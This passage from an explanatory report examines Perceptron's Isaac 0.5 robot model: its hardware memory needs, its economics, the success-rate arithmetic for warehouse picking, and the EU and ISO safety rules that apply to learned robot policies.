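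The Trump administration was considering a milder measure that month. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that three people told Reuters about a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The example was Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. If it went ahead and covered derived models, a retailer could have to disclose its use of a Chinese model because the robot arms in its warehouse run on a model derived from one.

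Some of the risks in the report are smaller for Isaac than for a Chinese online service. Isaac can run on a factory's own computers, so using it doesn't require sending camera footage to Alibaba, and Alibaba can't switch off a downloaded copy. Isaac may still have inherited unwanted behaviour from the original model. Perceptron trained the network on three trillion tokens of its own, which must have changed it a great deal, but no test can prove that none of that behaviour remains.

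The future supply of Chinese base models is a problem for Perceptron. Garbarino and Moolenaar note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Existing copies of Isaac would keep their Apache licence, but the next Isaac might need a different base. The Jerusalem Post lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as American open-weight options. Switching to one of them would satisfy a ban on Chinese models but would require repeating most of Isaac's training.

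## Use in warehouses and factories

Perceptron gives Isaac 0.5 away and hopes to earn money from related services. Companies that want help running the model on their own computers can contact its sales team. Perceptron also sells access to Mk1 by the token. It offered paid commercial licences for the earlier Isaac models, according to VentureBeat, but a factory doesn't need one for Isaac 0.5 because the model has an Apache licence.

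When Perceptron launched Mk1, it listed factories, construction sites and warehouses first among its target customers. It suggested using the model to find product defects, read dials on inspection rounds, spot breaches of safety rules and track stock. The list also included media companies, security firms and infrastructure operators. Most of these jobs need a camera but no robot, which makes them an easier first sale because a wrong answer can't make a robot mishandle goods.

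Perceptron raised $21 million in a funding round led by Bessemer Venture Partners, announced alongside Isaac in August 2026. It is unclear whether the sum includes earlier funding. Bessemer had invested by 16 April, when *Bessemer Predicts* (Levine, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) listed Perceptron among the firm's holdings. Either the round closed months before the announcement or Bessemer had invested before this round.

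Perceptron's round was small for robotics. A week later Lyte, which works on robot perception, raised $165 million (Dotson, 2026, *Lyte raises $165M at $1.6B valuation to bring accurate perception to robots*). Physical Intelligence had reportedly raised $600 million the previous November (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Jeff Bezos-backed Physical Intelligence raises $600M to improve its AI robot brains*). At an illustrative $100 an hour, 100,000 hours of teleoperation would cost $10 million, almost half of Perceptron's round. Much of Isaac's robot experience therefore probably came from cheaper sources, such as partners' recordings or UMI data.

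Perceptron's investor doubts that companies like it will profit soon. Levine and colleagues expect the near-term money in robotics to go to companies that sell complete systems, because a general model still needs data from the customer's site, integration with the hardware and people to keep the robots running. They think companies that sell only models will have to wait until 2028 or later. In the same article, Perceptron's chief executive, Armen Aghajanyan, says that companies which collect demonstrations and fine-tune policies "can solve narrow tasks, but they will not scale". Yet Perceptron tells customers to turn Isaac into a policy by fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Aghajanyan's argument works only if Isaac needs far fewer demonstrations at each site than other models do, and Perceptron hasn't published how many it needs.

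As of early December 2026, Perceptron had not named a customer for Isaac 0.5, and there were no public reports of a warehouse or factory using it. In June, before Isaac 0.5 existed, Perceptron said on its careers page that customers in manufacturing, logistics and security were using its systems, but it did not name them. The partners that VentureBeat described in May were using Mk1, some of them to check assembly steps on production lines.

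NVIDIA is also seeking business from the same factories. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes an October update that added a reference humanoid, datasets and simulation tools so that more industrial robot makers would use one set of software.

### Fitting 36 billion parameters into a robot's computer

Perceptron published Isaac's parameters as 32-bit numbers, which take up 144 GB. Most teams would run the model at 16 bits, which needs 72 GB. Rounding the parameters further, to 8 or 4 bits, saves more memory but can alter the robot's movements, and Perceptron hasn't reported how well Isaac works at either level.

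The table compares these sizes with three NVIDIA processors: Jetson Thor, a computer made to go inside robots; the H100, a data-centre processor; and the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Jetson Thor (128 GB) | H100 (80 GB) | RTX 4090 (24 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 144 GB | Too large | Too large | Too large |
| 16 | 72 GB | Fits | Fits, with 8 GB left | Too large |
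| 8 | 36 GB | Fits | Fits | Too large |
| 4 | 18 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits, with 6 GB left |

Isaac can therefore fit inside a robot, but Thor would run it slowly. NVIDIA says Thor supports robot policies such as GR00T N1.5, whose predecessor had 2.2 billion parameters. Isaac probably uses only slightly more for any one token, about 3 billion, but the robot's cameras produce many tokens at once. If each of 1,600 tokens used eight experts, every expert in a layer would process an average of 50 tokens. Almost all the experts would be in use, so the processor would have to read nearly the whole model from memory for each new set of images.

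Thor's memory delivers about 273 GB a second, so reading 72 GB takes at least 0.26 seconds. An arm that takes 50 commands a second would use 13 in that time, and the rest of the calculation would add to the delay. At 4 bits, the reading time falls to about 0.07 seconds. An H100 in a server reads memory more than ten times as fast as Thor and would need about 0.02 seconds at 16 bits.

### How many processors other models need

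Perceptron argues that rival general models need several cloud processors for each robot. NVIDIA's DreamZero, a well-known world-action model with 14 billion parameters, fits that description. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that it needed two GB200 processors to run about seven times a second.

Most of the other models need much less hardware. Chiam and colleagues report that π0.7 runs on a single H100 and that the robotics company Figure runs its Helix model entirely inside the robot. AMD's *pi0.5* specifies one graphics card with at least 32 GB of memory. Qualcomm's *Pi0.5* is a version compressed for a small chip, where the part that produces movements takes 31 milliseconds to run. Yotta Labs (2026) got about 136 commands a second from GR00T N1.7, which predicts 40 at a time, on a single RTX 4090.

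Even with DreamZero, several robots can share one processor. Chiam and colleagues ran the model on a single B300, a newer data-centre processor, to answer simulated requests from several robots in turn. Each answer gave a robot 1.6 seconds of movement. With seven robots, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot ran out of commands. The team had the model generate each answer in a single step without retraining it to do so, so the test measured speed but not how well the robots would have done their jobs.

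Perceptron's argument is also hard to reconcile with Isaac's size. Isaac has 36 billion parameters, while Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models at between 5 and 14 billion. Isaac would need two H100s to run at the precision Perceptron published.

### Onboard or remote

A battery-powered mobile robot can't practically carry a data-centre processor. Chiam and colleagues put a typical humanoid's battery capacity at about 2 kWh, while one of NVIDIA's data-centre Blackwell processors draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW. The processor alone would drain the battery in about an hour and a half, and it would need liquid cooling. Thor, NVIDIA's processor for robots, draws 40 to 130 watts. A mobile robot therefore has to run a small or heavily compressed model, or send its camera images elsewhere for processing.

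Choosing hardware is easier for the arm at the conveyor, because it is bolted down next to a power supply. A cabinet beside it could hold a workstation card such as NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory, enough to run Isaac at 16 bits. The images would travel a few metres by cable.

For a warehouse with many arms, one shared server in the building is probably cheaper than a computer on each arm. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a shared data-centre processor needs less memory per robot than onboard computers once about five robots share it. The threshold for advanced silicon is about seven robots. Isaac should suit this arrangement. If one arm's images already make the processor read nearly every expert, the processor can handle a second arm's images in the same pass while reading little more.

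But a fault in the server can stop every arm at once, and a network delay can leave an arm without new commands mid-lift. Chiam and colleagues recommend that each robot have a simple local controller to take over when the connection fails, and timers that reject any command that arrives too late.

### What 99% means on a production line

A robot that makes 600 picks an hour at 99% success fails six times an hour. Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on what happens after each failure. Suppose a pick takes six seconds and a failure stops the arm for two minutes until a worker clears it. If p is the success rate, then

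attempts per hour = 3,600 / (6 + 120 · (1 − p))

| Success rate | Failures in 600 picks | Attempts per hour, including stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 120 |
| 95% | 30 | 300 |
| 99% | 6 | 500 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 588 |

At a 95% success rate, the arm spends half its time waiting for help, and at 99% it still loses a sixth of its output. Levine and colleagues put the threshold for production at 99.9%, which by this calculation is about where failures stop mattering to the line's speed.

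A robot arm that detects its own failures can work with a lower success rate. If it succeeds 95% of the time and retries once after each failure, only 0.25% of boxes should need a person, provided that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Often it will be less likely, because a clear plastic bag that the model failed to see once is still clear on the second try. Isaac's ability to report whether a grasp held could be very useful, perhaps more so than a small improvement in grasping, since an undetected failure can send a parcel to the wrong town.

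The published result closest to Perceptron's approach falls far short of these rates. Levine and colleagues describe Meta's V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on just 62 hours of robot data. It picked up and placed objects successfully in 80% of attempts without training for the specific task. That is remarkable for so little robot data, but it would mean two failures a minute on the conveyor.

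Companies that have put learned policies into factories report better figures, though these are the companies' own. The robot maker Kepler says that a week of tuning on site raised its success rate from about 70% to 95%. That speed is a point in favour of policies that learn from new recordings. But to get from 95% to 99.9%, a company has to eliminate 49 of every 50 failures that the first week of tuning didn't fix. Lisa Yan, who worked on driverless cars at Waymo and now runs Argus Systems, says in Bessemer's article that even the step from 99% to 99.9% takes longer than most people realise.

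Industrial Next, a start-up founded by two former leaders of Tesla's factory automation, reports more than 99.9% accuracy and cycles of under 3.3 seconds. The figures come from YesPress' *Industrial Next Wants Your Robots to Stop Being Reprogrammed* (2026), a promotional profile, which also reports that the company has a system running at Apple's largest contract manufacturer. At that speed, 99.9% accuracy would still allow about one failure an hour. An electronics line also repeats the same few parts all day, whereas a parcel sorter may never handle the same pile twice, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Isaac would work in a warehouse.

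A buyer can test a claimed 99.9% success rate with a run of 3,000 picks, which takes five hours at 600 picks an hour. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, a run of that length would have no failures only about 5% of the time. The parcels have to be typical, though, and a test in March won't include the odd shapes people send in December.

### From download to working cell

Before running such a test, the buyer has to turn the downloaded model into a policy for its own arm by fixing the cameras in place, collecting teleoperation data and fine-tuning Isaac on that data. The buyer also has to connect the arm, the conveyor and the warehouse's order system.

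Fine-tuning Isaac takes more memory than running it. The usual method for adjusting every parameter needs about 16 bytes for each one, to store the parameter, its current correction and a record of past corrections. For Isaac that comes to 576 GB, which requires eight H100s. Teams can avoid most of this by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They could also rent the processors, since fine-tuning doesn't have to happen on site.

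Other companies sell robot setup as a business. In *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets, says its AI has cut robot*, Bishop (2026) reports on General Robotics, a start-up whose software automates much of the engineering that keeps robots from moving beyond pilot projects. The company says it has cut setup from a month to hours and has about a dozen customers and revenue in the millions of dollars. Perceptron has not yet named a partner that would do this work for Isaac buyers.

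### Safety rules for a learned policy

A downloaded model cannot be certified as a robot under any safety standard. The main international standard, ISO 10218, has two parts, both revised in 2025. The first sets requirements for the robot's manufacturer, and the second for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with its gripper, conveyor and fences into a working cell. The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements and rules for robots that share space with people, which used to be in a separate document. A warehouse that builds its own cell around Isaac takes on the integrator's duties, including the risk assessment.

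ISO standards are voluntary, but companies commonly use them to show that they meet the law. In the European Union, that law will be the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers changes made through software as well as hardware. If a factory adds Isaac to an arm it already owns, and the change creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures, the factory can become the machine's legal manufacturer. It then has to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and declare that the machine conforms to the regulation.

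The regulation is strictest about machine learning in safety functions. An independent body must assess any system that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Buyers therefore have a strong reason not to use Isaac for any function that protects people.

It would also be hard to show that a network with 36 billion parameters is reliable enough for a safety function, such as an emergency stop. Designers of industrial robots commonly have to show that such a function will fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of operation. For a relay or a safety controller, they can calculate this from the known failure rates of its components and from how the circuit detects its own faults. The network has no such components, so the only evidence would be testing. Reaching 95% confidence that it meets the limit would take about three million hours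 without a dangerous failure, or 342 years on one robot.

Each round of fine-tuning would also change the parameters and weaken the earlier evidence. Even a single test is hard to repeat exactly because of random noise in the Flow expert.

Integrators get around this by putting the limits outside the model. Isaac proposes a movement, and a separate safety-rated controller checks the arm's actual speed and position and cuts its power if either goes beyond a fixed limit. A fence with a locked gate, or a laser scanner on the floor, deals with people. The designer calculates how far away the scanner has to detect someone:

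distance = walking speed × stopping time + allowance

The calculation usually assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If the scanner, the controller and the arm together take half a second to bring everything to rest, a person covers 0.8 metres, and the allowance adds room for things like an outstretched hand. The calculation doesn't depend on what Isaac has learned, so the factory can fine-tune the model every week without redoing it, as long as the speed limit, the gripper and the loads stay the same.

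The protection requires a larger cell or a slower arm. An integrator can place equipment just outside the path of an arm that runs a fixed program, but has to assume that an arm controlled by Isaac may go anywhere inside its permitted zone at the highest permitted speed. A controller that checks speed and position also can't detect whether the gripper has a firm hold, so an arm could stay within every limit and still drop a heavy box on somebody's foot. Fences, a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails and a limit on the weight of the boxes have to protect people from such drops.
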